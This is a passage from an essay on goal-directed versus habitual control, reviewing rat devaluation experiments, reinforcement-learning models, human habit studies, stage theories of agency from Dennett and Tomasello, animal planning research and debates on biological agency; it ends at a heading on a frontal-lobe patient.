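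Suppose a press brings food with probability 0.05 in a given second, and not pressing never does. The contingency, which is the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.05. If the experimenter starts delivering free food with probability 0.05 in every second without a press, the contingency falls to zero, even though a press still brings food as often as before. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When one of the foods also came free, goal-directed rats cut back on the action that had earned it.

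The two tests correspond to Dickinson's two-part criterion, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) restates. An action is goal-directed if the animal knows that the action causes the outcome, and if it decides whether to act by judging the outcome against its current needs. This is close to Ngo's consequentialism, with some flexibility. It requires almost no scale, since the food arrives within seconds.

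Because the criterion has two parts, an animal could in principle meet one and fail the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* argues against calling a whole behaviour goal-directed or habitual based on one test, and recommends that researchers claim only what their manipulation shows. This seems right, because a rat that ignores a change in the food's value might still respond to a change in contingency.

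### Overtraining and brain damage

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training, but kept pressing for it after extensive training. With more training, the same action in the same box for the same food had changed from goal-directed to habitual.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat no longer experiences a link between how often it presses and how much food it gets, rather than through repetition as such. A well-trained rat loses that experience because it presses at a steady rate. This also explains why rats form habits sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20 on average, a rat that doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its food from 0.5 to 1 pellet a minute. On an interval schedule where food becomes available about once a minute and waits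 for the next press, the same change raises the yield only from about 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute.

Researchers at Cardiff University combined overtraining with brain damage in an experiment published in 2003. They operated on 32 rats, destroying the prelimbic region of the prefrontal cortex in 11 and the neighbouring infralimbic region in another 11. The other ten had sham surgery, with no damage. After excluding rats whose damage was misplaced or incomplete, the researchers had 27 left. Each rat learned to press one lever in one chamber, earning about 500 rewards, and a different lever in another chamber, earning 50. One lever earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. Before each test, the rat had unlimited access to one reward for an hour, which made that reward temporarily unattractive. It then had 15 minutes with each lever, in extinction.

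| Rats | Lever trained for 50 rewards | Lever trained for about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery (10) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | No reduction |
| Prelimbic damage (10) | No reduction | No reduction |
| Infralimbic damage (7) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | Pressed less for the devalued reward |

Rats with prelimbic damage acted out of habit even after brief training, while those with infralimbic damage stayed goal-directed even after long training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* presents this double dissociation as strong evidence that goal-directed performance depends on the prelimbic region and that the infralimbic region allows habits to take over.

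The pattern doesn't meet Shallice's stricter requirement, though. The rats with infralimbic damage were more sensitive to devaluation on both levers, so the groups could occupy different points on a single scale from habitual to goal-directed. The training phase provides better evidence for two processes. All three groups learned at the same rate, and by the end those with prelimbic and infralimbic damage were pressing the overtrained lever 15.3 and 14.1 times a minute. Rats can therefore learn to earn food without the ability to adjust when they stop wanting it. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum in the acquisition of skilled action sequencing in rats* similarly reports that neither kind of prefrontal damage changed how well rats learned longer sequences of actions.

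A single score for each rat would have hidden most of this. On the same day, an undamaged rat pressed one lever for its reward and the other from habit. By the end of training, undamaged rats pressed the overtrained lever 15.0 times a minute and the briefly trained one 8.9 times, so a score based on effort would have ranked the habit as more goal-directed. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing for a reward they had just eaten their fill of, but even they made fewer visits to the tray where it used to arrive.

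Seven rats is a small group, and the statistical test for the full pattern only just reached the usual threshold. Later work supports the idea of a switch between the two kinds of control but complicates the account of which brain regions are involved. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding by Infralimbic Cortex*, used light to silence the infralimbic region in mice during habitual presses. The mice became sensitive again to changes in what pressing achieved, so their habit had suppressed that sensitivity without destroying it. *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* (Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues, 2009) describes the prelimbic region's contribution as temporary, which suggests that goal-directed action doesn't depend on it throughout.

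Results from contingency tests are less clear. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes in Instrumental Contingency*, rats with damage to both prefrontal regions pressed at normal rates overall but adapted poorly when food began to arrive regardless of what they did. In an earlier experiment, inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region researchers associate with habit, had a similar effect, even though on the standard account it should have made the rats more goal-directed.

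### Calculated values and stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain the difference between goal-directed action and habit using reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward which actions to take. A model-based controller learns what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when choosing. A model-free controller stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after each result.

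Suppose that pressing yields food with probability 0.8 and that food is worth 10. The model-based controller calculates

value of pressing = P(food | press) × current worth of food = 0.8 × 10 = 8

The model-free controller starts with a stored value of 0 and updates it after every press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

The first rewarded press raises the stored value to 1, the next to 1.9, and after many presses it hovers around 8. Both controllers now assign pressing the same value, so nobody can tell from the rat's behaviour which one is controlling it.

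When the food becomes worthless, the model-based value falls immediately to 0.8 × 0 = 0. The stored value is still 8, because it contains no record of what produced it and the rat hasn't pressed since. In extinction, each unrewarded press lowers the stored value by a tenth, to 7.2, then 6.5, and to about 2.8 after ten presses. Habitual pressing therefore also declines during the test, so researchers compare devalued with non-devalued food instead of only checking whether pressing declines.

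Assigning values to actions doesn't show that a system is consequentialist, because a system acting from habit can do this too. Devaluation solves the practical part of this problem, because it lets an observer find out whether the values come from predicted outcomes without examining the system's internals. It doesn't separate consequentialism from planning. When an outcome lies several steps away, the model-based controller does both, since it searches through a tree of possible actions and their results. Dennett's contrast between Skinnerian creatures, which repeat actions that have been rewarded, and Popperian ones, which try out actions in imagination, also combines consequentialism with planning.

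Daw and colleagues also suggest why a brain would have both controllers. Model-based control makes better use of limited experience. For example, a rat might have to press a lever and then visit a tray to get food. The first time it finds food there, the model-free controller raises the stored value of visiting the tray, but the value of pressing doesn't rise until a later press leads to the now valuable tray. A model-based controller can connect pressing, the tray and the food immediately. But searching the tree of possible outcomes is slow and prone to errors that build up with each step, whereas looking up a stored value is quick and adds no such errors.

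In the model, the controller with the less uncertain estimate determines the action. After brief training, the model-based estimate in our example might be 8 ± 1 and the stored one 8 ± 3, so the rat acts on the model-based value and stops pressing once the food is worthless. After long training, the stored estimate might have narrowed to 8 ± 0.5, while errors in the search keep the model-based estimate at 8 ± 1. The rat then acts on the stored value and keeps pressing. A habit is an approximation that takes little computation and works well until something changes. Daw and colleagues stress that both controllers serve the same ends, so a habit is not an irrational impulse that interferes with good judgement.

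Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced the effect of overtraining and two exceptions to it. Rats with two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation, because they have less experience of each action. Actions close to the food, such as visiting the tray, also stay sensitive, because evaluating them takes fewer steps of search. The evidence for the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when they pooled the undamaged rats with two groups that had brain damage.

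Whether goal-directed or habitual control is more troublesome depends on what one wants to prevent. A goal-directed rat stops pressing the lever immediately when the food is made worthless, but a habitual rat doesn't. Blocking the lever stops the habit, but a goal-directed rat can switch to another way of getting food if it knows one.

### Knowing what pressing does and what the food is worth

A rat can fail the devaluation test even if it is fully goal-directed. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats often have to eat a food in their new state to learn that its value has changed, which they called incentive learning. A rat that learned to press while hungry and is now full may know that pressing yields food with probability 0.8, yet still value the food at 10 because it has never eaten that food on a full stomach. Its model-based value for pressing is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as the stored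 value, because the rat calculates correctly but uses an out-of-date value for the food.

An experiment with thirsty rats shows the same effect when a reward gains value. The rats learned two actions that earned different rewards, and had previously tried one of the rewards while very thirsty. When the experimenters made them very thirsty again and let them choose between the actions, they favoured the one that had earned that reward. The rats must have known which action produced which reward, or the earlier experience would not have led them to favour one action. But they couldn't judge the reward's current value from thirst alone.

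Knowledge of what an action causes is also separable from knowledge of what the outcome is worth, and Ngo's consequentialism requires both. A rat that lacks either will keep pressing the lever after the food is devalued, so the devaluation test alone can't show which is missing.

Daw and colleagues suggest a different interpretation of incentive learning, in which eating the food in the new state makes the model-based controller's estimate more certain and so helps that controller override the stored value. On their account, rats with the model-free controller disabled should no longer need this experience, because there would be no stored value to override. On Balleine and Dickinson's account, these rats should need it just as much, because the goal-directed system has to learn the new value.

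### Whether people form habits in the same way

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues adapted the experiment for people, who pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. The 15 people trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than the 16 trained for one day. For years this was the only experimental evidence that overtraining produces habits in people. De Wit and colleagues then reported five attempts to show the same effect, including two close replications.

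| Task | People | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

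People adjusted well in all five experiments. For instance, when the experimenters disconnected one of the shock electrodes, responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the signal for the shock that was still a threat. Longer training made no reliable difference in any of them. In the coin task and both snack tasks, the results were about four times as likely if training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one. That is moderate evidence for no effect, though a small effect could still have gone undetected.

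Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack experiment with 306 people in four laboratories and again found no overall effect of training (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, 2022). But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that the task produces habits so quickly that further training has little effect. Most people hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, 101 of 149 after moderate training and 111 of 157 after extensive training. Among the 199 people who completed questionnaires, those with low levels of anxiety and worry did show the expected effect of training, but this analysis was exploratory and the result needs to be tested separately.

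However, a person who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may not be acting from habit. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and the instructions don't make clear whether to stop. After the main test, de Wit and colleagues in Amsterdam ran a faster one and told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. On average, people responded 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and the training groups did not differ. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about other tasks, because it found that people whose behaviour looked habitual knew enough about the outcomes to have been acting on that knowledge.

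People may form habits but usually override them. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) gave half their participants a memory task during the devaluation test, and those participants responded more for devalued outcomes. Overriding habits would explain why healthy volunteers in a quiet room seem so goal-directed. A person who fails the test may therefore have ordinary habits but weak goal-directed control, which de Wit and colleagues think is likely in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

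Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) point out that the relation between habits and goals depends on how one defines a habit. Most modern accounts define it as a response that a context triggers directly. Wood and colleagues give the example of a professor who heads for his usual door although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and walks to another. His first move was habitual by this definition, but anyone who recorded only which door he finally used would call him goal-directed. Ordinary habits may also take much longer to form than laboratory experiments allow. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254.

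Researchers can use a separate decision task to estimate how much a person relies on model-based and on model-free learning. In the studies that de Wit and colleagues review, people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, as the computational account predicts, but the model-free estimates were unrelated to how people performed. These results support treating model-based learning as a measure of goal-directed control, but give no comparable support for treating model-free learning as a measure of human habit.

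## Dennett's and Tomasello's stages of agency

A single rat can have both goal-directed and habitual control. Some theorists treat kinds of control as stages that evolved in a fixed order. Dennett proposed the best-known sequence in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), and the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed a more detailed one in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). If every stage requires the earlier ones, we could infer most of an animal's traits of goal-directedness from its highest stage.

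### Where trial and error takes place

Dennett's four kinds of creature differ in where their trial and error happens. Suppose some berries in a forest are poisonous. Among Darwinian creatures, trial and error happens between generations. Individuals inherit different fixed tastes and learn nothing during their lives. Those that like the poisonous berries die, and the survivors pass on their dislike.

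A Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error during its own life. It eats a berry, feels ill and avoids that kind afterwards. This is much faster than evolution, but it works only if the first mistake isn't fatal. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it ate the berry, and rejects bad options without trying them. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses tools it gets from others, most importantly words. It can avoid the berry by reading a warning in a field guide, written because somebody else died from eating one.

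Dennett offered this as a simplification. In his scheme, all creatures have evolved designs, some can also learn from reward, and some of those can also predict. But prediction doesn't require learning from reward. A chess program can search through thousands of moves using rules its programmers wrote, without having learned from a win. The rats with infralimbic damage, which stayed goal-directed after overtraining, look somewhat like Popperian creatures without the Skinnerian part, although they may have formed habits that no longer controlled their behavior.

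The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures adds several traits at once. A Popperian creature considers actions in advance (planning) and chooses among them by their predicted results (consequentialism). Its model must also represent its own actions as making a difference, which is a minimal form of self-awareness. The category doesn't specify how far ahead the creature looks, so one Popperian creature could have a horizon of a few seconds and another of decades.

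### Tomasello's tiers of control

Tomasello starts from uncertainty. If a stimulus always calls for the same response, as in swallowing, a reflex can evolve. In less predictable circumstances, an animal has to decide for itself how to pursue its goals. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (Tomasello, 2024) models agents on control systems such as thermostats, which measure the temperature, compare it with a target and act on the difference. The next two stages each add a tier that supervises the one below, and the last extends control to groups.

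| Stage | Model animal | Proposed pressure | Control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizard | Insect prey that moves unpredictably | A feedback loop that starts or withholds one action at a time |
| Intentional | Squirrel | Competition with other goal-directed animals, including members of the same group | An executive tier that imagines and compares possible actions |
| Rational | Chimpanzee | Competition over fruit that grows in small clumps | A reflective tier that monitors and corrects the executive tier |
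| Socially normative | Human | The need to forage together, then competition between cultural groups | Shared control, in which partners hold each other to a joint goal |

A lizard has built-in goals, such as eating and avoiding predators, and makes a series of go/no-go decisions about them. When the situation changes, it freezes and then responds to the change. Tomasello thinks that a squirrel makes either/or decisions instead. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog summary of two of the book's chapters, retells the example of a squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch and can either jump down or go back to the trunk and climb down. The squirrel looks at the nut, then the trunk, then the nut again. Tomasello takes this to mean that it is comparing the two routes before it forms an intention.

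Great apes can also examine their own decisions. emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees earned rewards for standing blocks on end. The experimenters then added a block with a hidden weight that made it fall over, and the chimpanzees often inspected it closely. On Tomasello's account, they were using their reflective tier to find out why a method that usually worked had failed. He also includes logical inference in this stage. When an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shakes the empty one, a chimpanzee picks the other, as if it had reasoned that silence means no food.

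Chimpanzees sometimes hunt monkeys in a group, but afterwards each grabs as much meat as it can, whether or not it took part. Three-year-old children who complete a task together almost always divide the reward evenly. If one of them takes too much, the other protests, and the offender usually gives way. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* summarises Tomasello's explanation, which is that our ancestors began hunting together about a million years ago, and by about 400,000 years ago they couldn't survive alone, so individuals who didn't cooperate or share left no offspring. Populations grew, and by about 150,000 years ago people lived in larger cultural groups that competed for resources and enforced norms on their members.

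Much of this depends on how one interprets an animal's behaviour, because a go/no-go decision can look like an either/or decision. Tomasello makes this point himself about infants. When six-month-olds saw two stuffed animals, they tended to reach for the one that had behaved more nicely. But they may have liked that toy and gone for it without comparing the two.

He relies instead on tasks in which a child has to resist a strong tendency. Eight-month-olds can find a toy hidden under a single cloth. But if they have found it under cloth A and then watch someone put it under cloth B, they often search under A again. They don't reliably search under B until about 11 months. Until about the same age, infants who see a toy behind a glass barrier tend to reach straight for it and hit the glass instead of reaching around.

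Some evidence suggests that lizards also weigh one consideration against another. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats would enter a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, and reports similar results in iguanas and hermit crabs. A go/no-go decision could also depend on whether the attraction of the food outweighs the cold, so this doesn't prove that iguanas compare options as squirrels supposedly do, but it makes the boundary between the two stages hard to draw. Dennett draws it elsewhere, crediting reptiles and fish, along with mammals and birds, with some ability to sort through their options before acting.

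### Whether higher stages need the lower ones

Tomasello's rational stage requires the intentional stage by definition, because it monitors the executive decisions made at that stage. We can infer little from this about the traits within each stage. The intentional stage combines planning, consequentialism and the ability to hold back impulses and direct attention. The rational stage combines monitoring one's own decisions with understanding tools, drawing inferences and recognising what others intend. An animal might be excellent with tools but poor at noticing its own mistakes, and it would not fit any of Tomasello's stages.

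Neither sequence has a step for scale or for keeping to the same goal over a long period. Either trait could increase within a stage or decrease from one stage to the next. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn benefits months later, while a chimpanzee puzzling over a block wants a reward within minutes. The squirrel may not have the winter in mind, though, since burying nuts is largely innate.

Tomasello's account of child development also raises a problem for a strict order. In evolution, he places shared agency after rational agency, because great apes have the reflective tier but only humans form joint goals. In children, joint agency appears with the executive tier at 9 to 12 months, while the reflective tier appears at 3 to 4 years. Toddlers can therefore pursue goals with a partner before they can reflect on their own decisions, so part of the top stage doesn't seem to require the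 stage below it. Tomasello's 2024 paper partly allows for this by listing three forms of individual agency and treating shared agency as an addition to them.

### Planning in jays, apes, ravens and spiders

Experiments on planning test more directly whether the traits in a stage occur together. Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept jays in a cage with a room at each end. Over six days, each bird spent three mornings in one room, where it got breakfast, and three in the other, where it didn't. Then, one evening, the experimenters gave it whole pine nuts and a tray in each room for hiding them.

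The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts in one room in the morning and dog food in the other, and they tended to hide in each room the food it lacked. They had never had the chance to hide food in these rooms before, so past rewards couldn't have taught them where to put it. Raby and colleagues concluded that the jays were planning for the next morning. This would contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans can act on a need they will have later but don't have now.

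Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested a simpler explanation, that jays tend to spread their food around. A jay that hides food wherever that food has been scarce would produce both results without thinking about the future. Piero Amodio and colleagues (2021) tested Eurasian jays, a related species, in an experiment where this rule and planning predicted different patterns. Neither prediction held, and the birds spread their food roughly evenly over the available places. This leaves the original result without a confirmed explanation and suggests that it may not extend to other jays.

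Planning in jays might also be limited to hiding food, so researchers have looked for it in tasks that animals don't face in the wild. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus, let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and moved the ape to another room. The experimenters removed any tools the ape had left behind and let it return an hour later. The apes took suitable tools away and brought them back more often than expected by chance. One bonobo and one orangutan also did this after a 14-hour overnight wait.

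The apes already knew that these tools led to grapes, so they may have kept the tools because they had become attractive in themselves. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out by rewarding some apes just for bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus to use it on. Those apes did worse. Suddendorf objected that the experiment didn't show an animal planning for a need it didn't currently feel, because the apes presumably already wanted grapes when they chose the tool. His objection concerns motivation, and an animal could plan well for a desire it already has.

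Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) gave similar tasks to five ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to exchange a token with a person for food. In the tests, the box or the person was absent, and the ravens chose from a tray that held the useful object and several useless ones. They picked the stone in about 80% of trials when they could use it 15 minutes later, and in nearly 90% when they had to wait 17 hours. They also usually passed up a small piece of food for the stone or token, which they could use to get a better reward later.

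Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the ravens had previously earned rewards with the stone and the token but never with the other objects. The model-free controller from the previous section could therefore explain their choices. If a raven's stored value is 8 for the stone, 2 for a small piece of food and 0 for everything else on the tray, it takes the stone whether or not it expects to see the box again. Johan Lind (2018) simulated such a learner, with no representation of the future, and reproduced much of the ravens' behaviour. A long delay doesn't distinguish planning from reliance on stored values, because those values needn't fade overnight.

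Researchers can distinguish them by using several tools that have all brought rewards and varying which one the animal will need. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) did this with New Caledonian crows. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored a tool that had worked on a different one. A general preference for useful objects can't explain this. The sight of the apparatus might still have reminded the crows of the matching tool, so the result is better evidence that they chose for a specific task than that they imagined the future.

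Jumping spiders that hunt other spiders are the most surprising case. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson (2016) tested 15 species. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and water surrounded the tower's platform. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and take the correct one of two roundabout walkways. It couldn't see the prey after leaving the tower, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway to get to the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one.

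Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew (1999) had earlier found that *Portia*, the best-studied group of these spiders, follows simple rules when it scans possible routes, such as moving its gaze along a horizontal path and turning back where the path ends. The spider might then only need to remember which path held its attention, without imagining itself walking along it. But something similar could be true of the squirrel that looked from the nut to the trunk and back. So if inspecting the alternatives is evidence of an executive tier in squirrels, it is also evidence of one in spiders.

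The spider's detour is also harder in one respect than the glass barrier that defeats young infants. An infant who reaches around the barrier can still see the toy, while the spider has to keep going when it can no longer see its prey. The spider is dangerous to its prey because it can find its way around an obstacle, whether or not it can reflect on its own decisions.

None of these experiments shows an animal that plans but lacks the other traits of Tomasello's intentional stage. To show that, researchers would have to test for those traits and have good evidence that the animal failed because it lacked them, not because the task was unsuitable. The jays come close to a different dissociation, planning for one kind of problem but not for others. *Portia* is a weaker candidate for planning without the other traits than it first seems, because it is flexible in other ways too. When it invades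 another spider's web, it plucks the threads in different patterns and repeats the ones that draw the owner closer.

### Stages as a history

Tomasello can accept most of these findings. His sequence covers only the line of descent that led to humans, and he says he leaves out crows and parrots for this reason. In a passage quoted below emptywheel's summary, he writes that these birds have almost certainly evolved executive control much like that of mammals, presumably in parallel. A raven that plans as well as an ape therefore doesn't contradict his account. A review in the Italian magazine Doppiozero points out that the book begins with a branching tree rather than a ladder.

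He also describes the transitions between stages as gradual, and treats his model animals as stand-ins for extinct ones. He claims that new forms of control evolved on top of existing ones, as often happens in evolution. This claim is about the order in which traits appeared and how they are organised, so it could be true even if a modern lizard had some ability to compare options.

But an evolutionary order doesn't establish that later traits require earlier ones. Whales descend from animals with legs and swim well without them. We also can't infer the order in one lineage from the order in another. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI research could benefit from studying the series of agents that preceded humans. That may be good advice for designers, but the argument is harder to apply to AI systems because they didn't descend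 from those agents. Their developers could give them the traits in a different order or leave some out.

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, object to Tomasello starting with reptiles, since fish and many invertebrates also direct their own behaviour. They find it difficult to draw strict boundaries between levels, but still propose levels of their own, starting with the basic life processes of every organism. So the lowest stage depends partly on what a theorist counts as agency.

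### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

The best-known evidence for a great gap between insects and humans is a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance while she goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she does this every time, and one experimenter gave up after forty repetitions. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" from this story, and Ngo later borrowed it.

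*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did report forty repetitions with one wasp, and he found the other wasps he tried in that colony just as persistent. But he also reported that in another colony of the same species, the first wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three attempts and took it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did too. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with fixed instincts, treated these wasps as exceptions.

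Other researchers repeated the test over the next century, and most of them found at least some wasps that changed their behaviour.

| Researcher | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Took the prey straight in after four to seven repetitions, on three different days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then took it in |
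| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* wasps, up to 15 moves each | 12 repeated the visit every time, 10 took the prey in early, 5 gave up searching, 4 stopped for other reasons |

In Brockmann's study, the largest of these, the wasps that never changed their routine slightly outnumbered those that did, so the story has some basis. But Keijzer shows that a result that varied between colonies, species and individuals came to be treated as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps, and then about insects in general.

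The researchers also found good reasons for the repeated visits. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow to get into position to pull the prey in. Parasites might also have entered since the last visit. Brockmann thought that the wasps reposition the prey because it can easily get stuck if they pull it the wrong way. A wasp that repeats the visit may be taking a sensible precaution in a situation her ancestors seldom faced, in which a scientist keeps moving the prey.

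Keijzer also explains how the exceptions disappeared from the story. *The Science of Life*, a popular biology book of 1931, described Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold Fabre's account without naming him or mentioning the contrary result, and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer. Dennett quoted Wooldridge repeatedly from 1973 onwards, and Hofstadter brought the passage to a large audience in 1982. Keijzer suggests that the story spread partly because it suited opposite views of the mind. Fabre could use it to separate insects from people, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that people are also mechanisms.

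A wasp's flexibility also depends on which part of its behaviour one examines. Baerends found that a female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. She visits a nest without bringing food, checks how much the larva has grown and how many caterpillars remain, and adjusts how many she brings over the rest of that day and the next. Baerends confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars in artificial nests. Yet the same species could repeat the entrance routine twenty times. A single flexibility score would depend mostly on whether the experimenter had moved the caterpillar at the entrance or changed the number in the nest.

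### Profiles of animal species

Birch and colleagues reject a single scale for animals altogether. Their subject is consciousness, meaning subjective experience, and they argue that it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They propose five dimensions on which species can differ:

- how detailed the animal's perception is
- how finely it evaluates things as good or bad
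- how unified its experience is at one moment
- how well its experience is integrated over time
- how aware it is of itself as distinct from the world

Some of these resemble traits of goal-directedness. Integration over time includes planning, unity at a moment resembles one part of coherence, and self-consciousness resembles self-awareness. Outcome devaluation is among the tests they list for evaluation. But an animal might plan without any conscious experience, so evidence about goal-directedness isn't automatically evidence about consciousness, or the reverse.

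Unity of experience illustrates why a single ranking of animals would mislead. Birds have no structure like the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the cortex in mammals. In most pigeons, something learned with one eye transfers to the other only if it appeared in the lower frontal part of the visual field, which guides pecking. Birch and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that birds may have less unified experience than mammals. Yet crows and jays provide some of the best evidence of planning in any animal. If both findings hold up, these birds rank below many mammals on unity but above them on planning.

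Self-awareness doesn't follow Tomasello's stages neatly either. Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and magpies have reportedly passed the mirror test, in which an animal sees a mark on its body in a mirror and touches or inspects the mark. A 2019 study reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, also passes, but this result is controversial. Birch and colleagues don't think passing requires an animal to be aware of its own thoughts. They distinguish three grades of self-consciousness: telling one's body from the outside world, recognising one's body as a lasting object, and being aware of oneself as the subject of experiences. The mirror test concerns only the second.

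The dimensions can also divide further. Birch and colleagues refuse to give a species a single score for perception, because elephants probably have a much richer sense of smell than humans but less detailed vision. Even vision has several components, such as how much an animal takes in at once and how small a difference it can notice. One species clearly has richer visual experience than another only if it is better on all of them.

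Birch and colleagues require the five dimensions to be separable only in concept. They accept that, for example, better integration over time might help a species evolve a higher grade of self-consciousness. This standard is sensible but weak, because even a strict ladder could meet it. Their published profiles of elephants, corvids and cephalopods are conjectures, and they say that nobody can yet measure all five dimensions numerically. The case for profiling animals therefore rests more on how badly a single scale fits than on completed profiles.

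### Whether agency explains anything in biology

Both stages and profiles assume that it's useful to describe animals as having goals. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue against a recent movement in biology that attributes agency to every organism, even those without a nervous system. On their view, mechanisms explain how an organism works, natural selection explains why those mechanisms suit its circumstances, and calling the organism an agent explains nothing further. When the bacterium *E. coli* runs short of glucose and switches to digesting lactose, describing the genes and signals involved leads to better predictions than describing the switch as a decision.

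DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a goal is. Some biologists define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches from different starting points and returns to after a disturbance. Many organisms reliably stay close to the ground, and all multicellular organisms tend towards death, but neither is their goal. They also don't think it helps to say that simple organisms have a little agency. The wingless ancestors of birds couldn't fly even a little, and saying that they could wouldn't explain how flight evolved.

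This last point matters for profiles as well as ladders, because having a low rating on a trait is different from lacking it. If a worm doesn't compare outcomes at all, giving it 1 out of 10 for consequentialism suggests it does what a chimpanzee does, only less well.

DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism applies most directly to Tomasello's first stage, since a lizard's feedback loop might need no explanation beyond mechanism and selection. Tomasello is not their main target, however, because he explains agency through mechanisms that natural selection produced, and they allow that psychological explanations are useful for humans and perhaps for other neurologically complex animals such as primates. Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that their target is too broad. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco still maintains that agency is a psychological concept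 that biologists shouldn't extend to all life.

DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they say that only a human's own report can provide evidence for a goal unrelated to fitness. Devaluation experiments provide evidence of which outcome a rat is pursuing without any report. The same method could in principle distinguish a goal that promotes fitness from one that doesn't.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a more limited use of the idea. They point out that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. For example, the idea that a wasp visits her nest to check on her larva led to Baerends' experiment, in which he changed the contents of the nest and the wasp changed what she brought.

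## Patients with high intelligence who cannot organise their actions

Brain damage can leave a person able to solve difficult problems but unable to manage an ordinary day. The damage is usually in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. These cases are surprising because people have traditionally regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of the highest mental functions. The textbook chapter *The Frontal Lobes* suggests that scientists may have credited them with intelligence partly by default, because their function was so hard to establish. Unlike squirrels or ravens, these patients can tell researchers what they mean to do, which makes a gap between intention and action easier to see.

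### EVR's life after surgery

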